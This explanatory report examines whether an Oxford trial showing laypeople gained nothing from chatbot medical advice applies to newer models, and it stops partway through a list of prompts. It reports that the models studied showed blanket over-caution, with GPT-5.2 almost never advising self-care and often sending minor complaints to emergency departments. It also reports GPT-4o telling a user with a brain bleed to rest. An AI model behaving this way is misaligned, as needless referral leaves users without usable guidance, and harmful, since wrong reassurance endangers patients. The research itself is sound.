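# Do the Oxford findings on chatbot medical advice apply to newer models and dedicated health products?

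## What the Oxford trial tested and found

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce text. Users ask ChatGPT alone more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. eNCA's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* reports that about one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month. LLMs also score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, and health services in several countries have considered them as a first point of contact for patients. But an exam question already includes the relevant facts, while a person with a headache has to decide which facts to mention and how to interpret the answer.

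In February 2026, a team led from the University of Oxford published a randomised trial in Nature Medicine, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). It found that people who used one of three LLMs made no better medical decisions than people who used a search engine or any other source they liked. The same models did much better when the researchers gave them the cases directly.

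The three models were current in late 2024. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have released consumer health tools (Digital Health Insights, *Are AI chatbots worth it when patients aren't getting the right answers?*, 2026). Whether the Oxford result applies to newer models and these tools depends on what went wrong in the trial, and therefore on how the researchers ran it.

### The design

The researchers recruited 1,298 people online, most of whom had no medical training. The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), says the sample matched the demographics of the UK's adult population. The team preregistered the trial, filing its plan before collecting the data so that it could not choose its measures afterwards to suit the results.

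The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used one LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group did the same task without an assigned chatbot, and the researchers told them to use whatever methods they would normally use at home. Most typed the symptoms into Google or another search engine. Others relied on their own experience or the website of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. The trial therefore compared chatbots with people's usual methods, which already gave them a good deal of help, so it cannot show whether a chatbot is better or worse than having nothing to consult.

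Participants read a short invented medical scenario, or vignette, and made decisions as though it were happening to them. People who are really ill may behave differently. Doctors helped to write ten scenarios on conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, including gallstones, anaemia and pneumonia.

In one scenario, which VentureBeat described when the paper was still a preprint, a 20-year-old engineering student develops a severe headache on a night out with friends. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain, and needs emergency care at once. An important symptom is that it hurts him to look down. The scenario also says that he drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished some stressful exams, but these details matter little. Participants therefore had all the facts a doctor would want, but had to decide what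 to type.

Published accounts differ on how many scenarios each participant worked through. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the number as one, while the publisher's news release, carried in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, says each participant worked through all ten. The difference affects how many answers each percentage is based on, but not the percentages themselves.

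People in the chatbot groups had to send the model at least one message and could send as many as they liked. The researchers chose GPT-4o because it was popular, Llama 3 because Meta publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run it, and Command R+ because it can look up documents on the web while composing an answer. They connected to the models through programming interfaces rather than consumer apps. According to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, they also left out the system instructions that companies normally use to shape a chatbot's behaviour. The GPT-4o group therefore used the model behind ChatGPT, but not quite the product that ChatGPT customers had at the time.

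### What counted as a right answer

Each participant was asked which medical conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do about them. The researchers counted the first answer as correct if it named at least one relevant condition. The options for the second, known in medicine as the disposition, ranged from self-care at home, through seeing a general practitioner (GP), to calling an ambulance. Choosing a disposition is a form of triage, which means sorting cases by how urgently they need care. A team of doctors set the correct answers for every scenario by unanimous agreement.

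The disposition matters more for a patient's safety than identifying the condition. Someone with a brain haemorrhage may die if they stay in bed, even if they have correctly identified it, and they do not need to know its name to go straight to hospital.

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios directly, without a participant. Standalone accuracy is how often a model is right in this test, and assisted accuracy is how often people are right after using the model. Most discussion of the trial concerns the gap between the two.

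### The results

The standalone figures for each model come from The Decoder's account of the preprint, and their averages match the averages Bean and colleagues published in the journal.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
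| People using one of the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | about 43% |

"At most" here refers to the best of the three chatbot groups; the other groups scored lower.

The models alone identified conditions correctly about 95% of the time, while people using them did so about a third of the time. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that this comparison is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise in LLMs had probably written the queries for the standalone test. This is a fair criticism of the size of the gap. The 94.9% figure shows what a model can do with a complete and orderly description, which no real patient supplies. It is therefore better to treat it as an upper limit than as a level of performance that users' mistakes reduced.

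For choosing the right level of care, the gap between the models alone and the participants using them is much smaller, and the models account for more of the failure. Even when given the full scenario, they chose correctly only about 56% of the time on average, and Llama 3 did so less than half the time. If every participant had pasted in the full text and copied out the answer, their average score would have been some 13 points above the control group's. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested a reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. She said models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and get far less exposure to the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make from experience.

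Chatbot users and the control group were level on disposition, at around 43%, but chatbot users did worse on conditions, at no more than 34.5% against 47%. Adam Mahdi, the paper's senior author, told Science News that the difference on conditions was statistically meaningful. Bean and colleagues wrote in their abstract that chatbot users were "no better than the control group" on either measure, which is accurate but covers two different findings. *AI in primary care*, a commentary for GPs by Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), states them separately, but press coverage has often blurred them. Digital Health Insights, for example, reported that neither measure differed statistically from the control group, then gave a figure that shows one of them did.

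That figure is an odds ratio, meaning the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users'. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a group that succeeds 47% of the time has odds of 47 to 53, or about 0.89. VentureBeat reported that the control group was "76% more likely" to be right, which overstates the difference, since a success rate of 47% is about 36% higher than one of 34.5%. The difference is still large, given that the tool could identify a relevant condition 95% of the time on its own. Digital Health Insights also reported that the control group had a 1.52-times advantage in naming conditions from a list of the more serious "red flag" possibilities.

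Payne and colleagues point out that chatbot users and the control group both tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were. The chatbots did not reliably correct this. Choosing or advising less urgent care than a case needs is called under-triage. Over-triage, the opposite error, wastes time and money but is less likely to be fatal.

### Three problems in the conversations

To find out why users did so much worse than the models, the researchers read the chat logs, inspecting about 30 conversations by hand. They identified three problems.

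The first was that users often did not know what information the model needed. One participant with the gallstones scenario wrote of severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, could cause vomiting and seemed to coincide with a takeaway. The message left out where the pain was and how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. Mahdi told Science News that people tend to give information gradually instead of all at once.

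The researchers also found that small changes in wording could change the advice a great deal. Two participants with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to seek emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache, to be treated with rest in a dark room and over-the-counter painkillers. In their research group's summary of the trial, lead author Andrew Bean and colleagues write that mentioning a return from Saudi Arabia had a similarly dramatic effect on the answers.

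The headache example is partly a case of missing information. The second user did not say that the headache had started suddenly, which is a clue to a haemorrhage that a doctor would want to know about. But this omission does not excuse GPT-4o's reply. The user did report a stiff neck and light sensitivity, which GPT-4o had linked in the first conversation, together with the sudden pain, to possible meningitis or a brain haemorrhage. The reply to the second user included no warning about either condition and no question about how the headache had started.

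The third problem was that the models' answers often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users could not tell them apart. Some of the output was wrong. *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, beSpacific's excerpt from a 404 Media report, mentions a partial US phone number and a suggestion to call the Australian emergency number, although all the participants were in Britain. In other conversations, users did not take up a correct condition that the model had named. The models named at least one correct condition in 65 to 73% of conversations, roughly twice as often as users did in their final answers.

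Accounts of the trial differ on how much users were to blame. The New York Times attributed about half of the mistakes to user error, while Science News attributed most of the problem to how people engaged with the models. In the press release, Bean and colleagues describe a two-way breakdown in communication rather than blaming users' descriptions alone. Bean has also said that the burden of writing the perfect question should not necessarily fall on the user. Doctors ask patients for information they have left out, and Bean thinks chatbots should do the same.

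### What the authors concluded

Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested was ready for direct patient care. They recommended that developers systematically test these systems with human users before offering them to the public for healthcare, and Mahdi compared such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

The recommendation is based on another part of the study, in which the researchers checked whether tests without human users would have revealed the problem. They compared each model's score on questions from MedQA, a standard set drawn from medical licensing exams, with its users' score in the trial. The model's score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and in some cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

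The researchers also tested the same three models with simulated patients. They instructed a second LLM to play a person with the symptoms in the scenario, writing short messages in plain language without using medical knowledge or making up new symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, against at most 34.5% for the human participants, so a developer who relied on them would have greatly overestimated how well people do with these models. Neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted where the human users would fail. A newer model's higher exam score, or its success with simulated patients, is therefore weak evidence that people who use it will make better decisions.

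Some of the research group's public statements go further than its data. In its summary, the group says people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with a chatbot. The trial supports the claim about online searches for naming a condition, since most of the control group searched. It doesn't support either claim for deciding what to do, because the groups did equally well at that. Payne and colleagues are more measured in their commentary. They say it is premature to claim that LLMs are ready for unsupervised use with patients, and they see better prospects for them in writing notes and summarising records. The research group plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

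### The age of the models

Mahdi told Science News that the models were state of the art when the researchers ran the study in late 2024, and already so accurate that their medical knowledge would be hard to improve. "The problem was interaction with people," he said. The trial included no reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.

When the paper appeared on 9 February 2026, OpenAI was about to remove GPT-4o, the best-known model in the trial, from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) had announced in January that it would do so on 13 February, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Most had moved to GPT-5.2. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Cohere had begun retiring the original April 2024 version of Command R+ in September 2025 and recommended newer models in its place (*Announcing Major Command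 Deprecations*, Cohere, 2025).

OpenAI responded that the models now behind ChatGPT answer health questions significantly better than the one the researchers tested. A company spokesperson cited internal data in which many newer models made far fewer of the common kinds of mistake, including errors in potentially urgent situations. Those data concern the quality of the models' answers, which was already high in 2024, at least for naming medical conditions.

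## Where correct advice was lost between model and user

A conversation with a chatbot must succeed at three stages to help someone name their condition. First, the model must be able to recognise the condition from a full description, which standalone accuracy measures. Second, the medically relevant facts must get from the user into the conversation (elicitation). Third, the user must recognise the right suggestion among everything the model has written and adopt it (uptake).

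The Oxford trial gives a figure for each stage. A newer model might offer more medical knowledge, better questions or clearer explanations, and each improvement would reduce the loss of correct advice at a different stage.

### How much went missing at each stage

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario and 65 to 73% of the time in conversation with participants, but participants' final answers included one at most 34.5% of the time. The rate fell by 22 to 30 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation (elicitation), and by another 30 to 39 points between the conversation and the final answer (uptake). The loss at uptake was at least as large as the loss at elicitation, and possibly much larger.

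When the models talked to participants, they kept about 68 to 77% of their standalone accuracy, and participants then kept only about half (47 to 53%) of the models' correct suggestions. The figures for GPT-4o are similar. It named a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, according to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, compared with 94.7% on its own. Accuracy therefore fell 29 points between the standalone test and the conversations, and at least 31 more between the model's suggestions and the participants' answers.

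Both labels are slightly imprecise. The elicitation loss covers every reason a model did worse in conversation, including poor handling of facts the user supplied. The uptake figure probably overstates the chatbots' contribution, since a participant who recognised anaemia unaided counted as correct whatever the model had written.

One reason participants dropped half of the correct suggestions is that they had to choose among the suggestions they were given. The Decoder reported that the models offered about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation and that participants adopted about 1.33 of them, of which only about a third were correct. Someone who picked 1.33 of 2.2 suggestions at random would keep any given one about 60% of the time. Participants kept the correct ones about half the time, so they seem to have been no better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. The comparison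 is rough because the averages include conversations in which the model suggested nothing correct.

Rebecca Payne, a GP and the trial's medical lead, gives another reason in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Chatbots frequently mentioned the relevant diagnosis during the conversation, but participants did not always notice or remember it when they answered. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, an article for the British Medical Association's magazine, describes a slightly different problem, in which the user no longer considered the right diagnosis a real possibility by the end of the chat. A shorter reply might help a user who never noticed the word "gallstones" in a long one, but a user who read it and dismissed it needs a reason to take it seriously. In some conversations, the model may also have moved on to another explanation. Neither article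 indicates how common each problem was.

### What better questioning could have achieved

If a chatbot had asked every question a good doctor would ask, and so had the full facts, it would have named a relevant condition about 94.9% of the time. If participants had still adopted about half of the correct suggestions, 45 to 50% of them would have given a correct answer. On these assumptions, even perfect questioning would only have brought chatbot users about level with the control group, who mostly used a search engine and answered correctly 47% of the time.

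The same arithmetic works for other improvements, if each is made alone and the other stages stay as they were in the trial.

| What changes | Users who name a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the trial's result) | at most 34.5% |
| The model recognises every condition from a full description | about 36% |
| The model always obtains all the facts | about 45 to 50% |
| Users adopt every correct suggestion | 65 to 73% |
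| Control group, for comparison | 47% |

Perfect medical knowledge would have added only about two percentage points, at least for these ten scenarios, because the models' standalone accuracy was already close to 100%. If users had taken up all the correct advice the models gave them, they would have done far better than the control group, even with no improvement in the models' knowledge or questions.

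These numbers are illustrative because they combine a range across three models with an upper limit for the participants, without matching each group of users to its own model. For GPT-4o, where a closer match is possible, the estimate for perfect questioning is no more than 50%, so the mismatch probably does not affect the overall result much.

The assumption of constant uptake is more doubtful. A model with all the facts could make one firm suggestion instead of several vague ones, and people would probably adopt the firm suggestion more often. Even a small change in uptake would matter, because with perfect questioning, chatbot users would match the control group at an uptake of 49.5% and do better than it at anything higher.

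Some evidence from doctors suggests that whether people adopt a model's correct advice depends on how the model presents it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers that doctors gave unaided with their answers to the same questions after seeing an LLM's advice. When a doctor had been wrong and the LLM was right, the doctor adopted the correct advice 64.3% of the time. That rate was 34% when the advice came without a supporting citation and 77% when it came with one. These rates may not apply to the public, who are less able to judge medical advice, but the 43-point difference makes it unlikely that adoption depends only on the user.

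The citations also made doctors more likely to accept incorrect advice. Doctors whose own answer was right resisted such advice 92% of the time when it had no citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Making a chatbot more persuasive therefore helps only to the extent that the chatbot is right. In the Oxford scenarios, the chatbots usually named conditions correctly but were often wrong about what to do.

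### Choosing what to do

For disposition, the models' own judgment limited participants' accuracy more than the loss of advice between model and user. On their own, the models were 56.3% accurate, almost 44 points short of a perfect score, compared with five points short for naming a condition. Participants scored 44.2% on disposition, about 12 points lower than the models alone. A model with better judgment could therefore help users even if it asked no more questions and explained itself no better.

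A better model would help people who follow its advice and do little for people who ignore it. Participants who used chatbots did about as well as the control group, which is consistent with either behavior. Perhaps they mostly followed the chatbots, and the advice they got in conversation was right about as often as their own judgment would have been. Or perhaps they mostly kept to their own view of how serious the symptoms were, and the chatbot made little difference.

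The 56.3% figure may also depend partly on the test format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five more recent models on triage in two formats. They were right 63.6% of the time when they had to pick from fixed options, as in an exam, and 70.1% of the time when they could reply freely to messages written as a patient might write them. The researchers also changed the models' background instructions, so the 6.4-point difference does not isolate the effect of fixed options. It still suggests that a standalone score for disposition is less reliable than one for naming a condition.

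Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints* reports a test of 22 versions of ChatGPT on the cases of 45 real patients. The best version was 74% accurate, and accuracy had improved only slightly since GPT-4.

### The two headache conversations

In the trial's best-known example of bad advice, GPT-4o gave contrasting replies about what care to seek for the student's headache. The Star printed both exchanges, each with one message and one reply.

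The reply that recommended rest ended with the stock advice to consult a professional if symptoms persisted or worsened. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to the participant who had said twice that the headache came on suddenly, mentioned trouble concentrating, and asked what to do.

These messages differ by more than the "very, very small words" that Andrew Bean told the New York Times "make very big differences." Only one mentions the sudden onset, the extreme severity and the lost concentration, and asks directly what action to take. Any of these differences could have changed the reply, and so could chance, since an LLM can answer the same message differently on different occasions. Adam Mahdi told Science News that nobody knows why such subtle changes in description altered the answers so much. The pair shows that GPT-4o could give dangerous advice to someone with a haemorrhage, but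 it is weaker evidence that one word was responsible.

GPT-4o had grounds for a warning even though the user who was told to rest hadn't said how the headache began. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley (2026), in *Medical chatbots*, points out that sudden onset and a stiff neck are both signs of something very serious. The user's message mentioned the stiff neck. It also said that the participant could not look down, an important clue in the scenario that the other message left out.

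The model could also have asked the participant, who had the scenario to hand and could have answered in a few words. Lumley argues that learning what to ask a non-specialist is an important part of a doctor's training, as it is for lawyers and plumbers, and sees no barrier in principle to a model learning to take an adequate medical history. Kerstin Denecke, who develops health chatbots at the Bern University of Applied Sciences, said at a press briefing in April 2026 that a person doing triage knows which facts are essential, while a chatbot seldom says that it lacks the information to judge (transcript in Science Media Center Germany, *Chatbots als Erstkontakt bei medizinischen Fragen*, 2026). An ordinary user types in the symptoms and asks for help.

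GPT-4o therefore seems mostly at fault in this conversation, but its only failure of elicitation was the question it didn't ask. Reassuring the user on partial information was an error of medical judgment, which a test that supplies the whole scenario would not detect.

### The gallstones conversation and the question of user error

In the gallstones conversation, the participant reached the wrong conclusion because they adopted the model's incorrect suggestion. Command R+ suggested indigestion, or reflux according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Not a real doctor*.

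The user left out the location of the pain, which would have helped a great deal because gallstones typically hurt in the upper right of the abdomen. But the user did link the pain to takeaway food, which is often fatty, and attacks of pain after fatty food are also typical of gallstones. Command R+ therefore had reason to consider gallstones and to ask where it hurt.

The Star reports an estimate that user error, mainly missing information, caused about half of the mistakes. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, in which elicitation accounts for 36 to 50% of the total loss in naming medical conditions. The estimate is imprecise, though. If "about half" means 15 of the 30 conversations that the researchers inspected by hand, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical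 decision-making* (2026), participants sometimes gave the models incorrect as well as incomplete information.

"User error" is also a questionable name for the problem. Both of these failures could be blamed on the user for leaving out a key fact, or equally on the chatbot for answering when it should have asked a question. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that patients leave things out because they don't know what is relevant, and may lie out of embarrassment. For this reason, clinicians who are the first to see patients train to ask questions in a particular, repetitive way.

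*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed HealthChat-11K, a collection of real conversations in which people sought health information from LLMs, and found that users may unintentionally omit context, which can lead to misleading answers. So acting out an invented illness does not fully explain the omissions in the trial.

### The argument that the result carries over

Payne notes that a common response to studies like this one is that AI moves faster than academic publishing. One reply is that the age of the models hardly matters. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

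- The failure in the trial lay in the interaction between people and models, since the models already had the medical knowledge.
- Newer models improve mainly in medical knowledge.
- Therefore, people who use newer models will still make no better decisions than people who use search or their own judgment.

The claim about interaction rests mostly on Mahdi's comments to Science News. If both premises are right, the argument is strong when the task is naming a condition, where perfect knowledge would have added only about two points.

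Payne writes that studies of patient triage with later model versions suggest the same problems remain. But a triage study without human users measures the model's judgment, so it can show that models still give poor advice but not that people still fail to get good advice out of them, which is a different problem and would need a different remedy from developers.

#### Did the failure lie in the interaction?

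For disposition, the claim is mostly wrong, because the models chose badly even with the full scenario. For naming a condition, it correctly describes where the loss occurred, but the models may still have contributed to that loss. In *AI medical chatbots*, a column for The BMJ, Helen Salisbury (2026) objected to a trial author's question about why humans fail when they interact with LLM-based tools. She asked, "Is it really the humans who are failing?" and argued that deciding what to include and what to set aside in a patient's story is a doctor's skill that LLMs lack.

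Research on other models supports part of this objection. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 multi-turn consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the wrong diagnosis. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether an infectious illness followed a particular exposure. In another 40%, the model had enough evidence but hedged or talked in general terms about further tests. Both are failures in how the models conducted the conversation, which developers can change.

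Ute Schmid questioned the size of the failure because experts had probably written the queries for the standalone test. The researchers in fact gave the models the full text of the scenarios, but her objection still holds because patients do not describe themselves the way a medical case is written.

Schmid's objection affects only the estimated loss at elicitation. If a fairer test, with complete descriptions in everyday language, had given a standalone accuracy of 80%, that loss would shrink from 22–30 points to 7–15. The loss at uptake would stay at 30–39 points, because its calculation does not use the standalone figure. The objection therefore weakens the claim that users' poor descriptions caused a large loss, but not the finding that participants dropped about half of the correct suggestions they received.

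The trial's simulated patients, played by an LLM, used plain language and still did about 26 points better than the best group of human participants, which suggests that expert wording does not explain the whole gap. However, an LLM is probably better than most people at choosing which facts to mention and at picking out the most likely diagnosis from a reply.

bidt's *Health advice from a chatbot?*, a summary of Schmid's comments in the German press, gives the main causes of error as users' inexperience in writing queries and lack of basic medical knowledge. Both will remain when a company releases a new model, which supports the view that the Oxford findings apply to newer models. But Schmid also thinks that specialised, quality-assured chatbots could help people decide whether they need a doctor, which assumes that good design can make up for some of what users lack.

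#### Do newer models improve mainly in knowledge?

This premise is the weakest part of the argument, because developers also train models in how to conduct a conversation. OpenAI told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times as likely as the earlier version to ask a follow-up question. That figure is hard to interpret without the earlier rate. It could mean a rise from 2% of replies to 12%, or from 10% to 60%, and only the second would change the typical conversation. People do seem willing to answer such questions. Participants in the research for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) valued a chatbot that asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

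Medical knowledge is also less separate from interaction than the argument requires. A model with better clinical judgment might recognise the danger in a stiff neck and sensitivity to light without being told how the symptoms began. Its accuracy would then fall less when users described their symptoms badly, even if it never asked a question. A test that supplies every fact would not show most of this improvement, because the older models already scored about 95% on such a test.

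#### Would users still gain nothing?

Even if newer models improved only in knowledge, the conclusion would be too strong for disposition, because the older models' judgment there left so much room for improvement. For naming a condition, the outcome depends mainly on whether users take up the chatbot's answer. If a chatbot asks excellent questions but presents its answer as one item in a list, its users could still do only as well as people who search. They could do much better if it also makes clear which possibility matters most and why.

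Elena Link, who studies health communication at the University of Mainz, said at the April briefing that search engines increasingly have AI built in, which blurs the line between searching and asking a chatbot. The Oxford control group's 47% came from searches in late 2024, but a newer chatbot has to outperform the search engines available at the same time. Only trials that measure users' final decisions can show whether it does.

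## How much better newer models' medical answers are

The models in the Oxford trial were already close to perfect at naming conditions from a full scenario, but they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. Newer models' answers therefore have the most room to improve on level of care.

OpenAI reports large gains in the quality of ChatGPT's health answers, mostly on tests it designed itself. Researchers in Berlin, who looked only at advice on whether and where to seek care, found no overall improvement in models up to GPT-5.2, which did worse than GPT-4o.

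### How HealthBench works

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations for testing LLMs. For each conversation, doctors write a rubric that lists what a good reply should include or avoid and assigns points to each item. The model being tested writes the next reply, another LLM checks it against the rubric, and the score is the share of available points the reply earned. For a message about a sudden, severe headache, a reply might earn points for sending the user to an emergency department and lose points for recommending rest. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the rubrics cover accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and appropriate escalation.

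This is closer to real use than a licensing exam, because the model has to write a reply instead of picking one. But the score combines several qualities, so a model can raise it by writing more clearly or more fully without getting better at judging whether someone needs a GP or an ambulance.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a harder version built around clinicians' work. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean a model gets half of ordinary health questions wrong. Doctors who wrote their own replies,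 with unlimited time and internet access, scored only 43.7.

### OpenAI's results in 2026

GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, is available to free ChatGPT users. OpenAI reports that the model does about as well on the company's health tests as OpenAI's "Thinking" (reasoning) models.

OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 Instant with doctors. One group of physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations without using AI. A separate panel rated 3,500 responses from the physicians and the models for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for a health decision. GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than the doctors and GPT-4o in all five categories, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than the doctors or the older models to miss warning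 signs or leave out a necessary question.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT now writes better answers than it did with GPT-4o. However, the company ran the comparison itself, and doctors judged the answers. A reply that a doctor considers helpful for a decision may still leave a worried patient unsure what to do.

OpenAI says the share of ChatGPT's health replies flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% over two months. The flags come from automated monitors that the company runs on ChatGPT's health conversations, which amount to billions of messages a week. The Decoder described the change as a fall in incorrect health statements, but a flag marks only a possible error. OpenAI also gave no starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%.

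In any case, the figure is weak evidence of whether a model recommends the right level of care. A reply can be dangerous even if every statement in it is true, as GPT-4o's advice to rest was in the Oxford headache scenario.

In July 2026 OpenAI released figures for its GPT-5.6 models. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) states that all of them outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, and calls GPT-5.6 Sol, which only paying users get, OpenAI's strongest model for health. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists OpenAI's launch score for GPT-5.6 Sol as 60.5. In April, The Decoder reported scores of 46.2 for GPT-5, 45.9 for GPT-5.2 and 48.1 for GPT-5.4. Taken at face value, scores barely changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, then rose about 12 points by GPT-5.6 Sol.

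That rise is uncertain because the July score is adjusted for the length of replies, and the April scores may not be. A model's setup also affects its score. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical professionals that can search the medical literature. The same model gained about 11 points this way without new training, although The Decoder cautions that some of the gain may come from how OpenAI built the benchmark.

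### Twenty-two versions of ChatGPT on the same cases

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) of Technische Universität Berlin tested 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 45 cases. (This is the study that Bionity summarised.) The cases came from people who had described their symptoms online and asked what to do, and two doctors agreed on the right answer for each. Two people needed emergency care, 30 needed to see a doctor but not urgently, and 13 could look after themselves. The researchers chose these proportions to match the problems people bring to online advice tools.

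Every model answered each case ten times, giving 9,900 answers in total. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time and the worst, GPT-4.1 nano, 44%. Newer models were no more accurate overall than older ones. Every model except GPT-5 recognised both emergencies on every attempt. GPT-5 failed to recognise an emergency in 5 of 40 attempts.

Self-care cases, the harmless complaints, made up 29% of the set but accounted for 70% of all errors. They included a ligament strained the day before and a day of mild diarrhoea, according to the university's press release, Health Capital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*. No model was right on these cases more than about half the time, and several never recommended self-care.

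In a follow-up, *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel tested ten models on the same 45 cases and broke down the results for each model. The table shows six of the models. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated score of an adviser who told everyone to see a doctor in the next week or so.

| | All 45 cases | Non-urgent doctor's visit (30 cases) | Self-care (13 cases) |
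|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 90.3% | 2.3% |
| o3 | 70.7% | 93.7% | 13.1% |
| o4-mini-high | 68.9% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 70.7% | 92.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 80.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Same advice for everyone | 66.7% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4o did slightly worse than the adviser who always gives the same answer, and the best reasoning models did only slightly better than that adviser. GPT-5.2 did much worse than all of them, so ChatGPT users who moved to it from GPT-4o got a model that was less accurate on this test. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended self-care, and it recommended an emergency department for non-urgent problems in roughly 20 to 29% of attempts. In the larger study, 216 of the 217 wrong answers from GPT-5.2 with reasoning recommended more urgent care than necessary.

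The test's artificial format may explain some of this, since the models had to choose one of three levels of care and couldn't ask questions. But over-referral also appears when models reply freely. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers rated 34% of the questions as low urgency, yet 97% of the replies recommended a medical professional. That 97% includes replies that suggested a doctor only if the symptoms got worse. Outright or urgent referrals made up 74% of DeepSeek-V3's replies and 88 to 89% of the other models'. All four models did use more urgent language for more urgent questions.

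### What constant caution is worth

Kopka and colleagues accept that some over-triage is sensible but object to its extent. Kopka argues in the Health Capital release that a recommendation that is almost always the same no longer gives people any real guidance.

The study's figures can be used to calculate how informative a chatbot's advice to see a professional is. Of the 45 cases, 32 needed a professional, so before asking a chatbot, someone with one of these problems has a 71% chance of needing one. If GPT-5.2 with reasoning tells them to see a professional, the chance is still 71%, because it tells nearly everyone that. If o4-mini-high gives the same advice, the chance rises to about 80%.

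However, when the less cautious model, o4-mini-high, recommended self-care, it was wrong in 44 of 107 answers (41%). None of those 44 cases was an emergency, but all of them needed a doctor, so a user would be unwise to stay at home on the model's advice alone.

Inconsistency makes the advice even less useful. GPT-5 gave both right and wrong answers to the same input in 42% of cases, according to the release, so two people who typed identical messages could easily have received different advice. Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of ten answers raised accuracy on self-care cases by 14 percentage points on average, but they warn users not to try this because it could hide a real emergency.

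It's hard to say how GPT-5.2's caution would have affected the Oxford participants. They tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were, so a model that erred towards urgent care might have corrected them. But Kopka and colleagues write that laypeople usually recognise emergencies and have more trouble deciding when self-care is enough. The mix of cases may explain the difference, as several of the Oxford scenarios described dangerous conditions and only two of the Berlin cases were emergencies. Two emergencies are also too few to show that newer models are safe in an emergency. Pulse Today reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies in a separate test.

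### Prompts modelled on how people decide

Some of the over-triage in earlier models depended on how the researchers asked the question. Kopka and Feufel wrote two longer prompts based on psychological accounts of how people decide when information is incomplete:

- Recognition-primed decision-making is the theory that people compare a situation with ones they know, recall what usually works, and imagine doing it before they act. The first prompt told the model to follow those steps with the patient's case.
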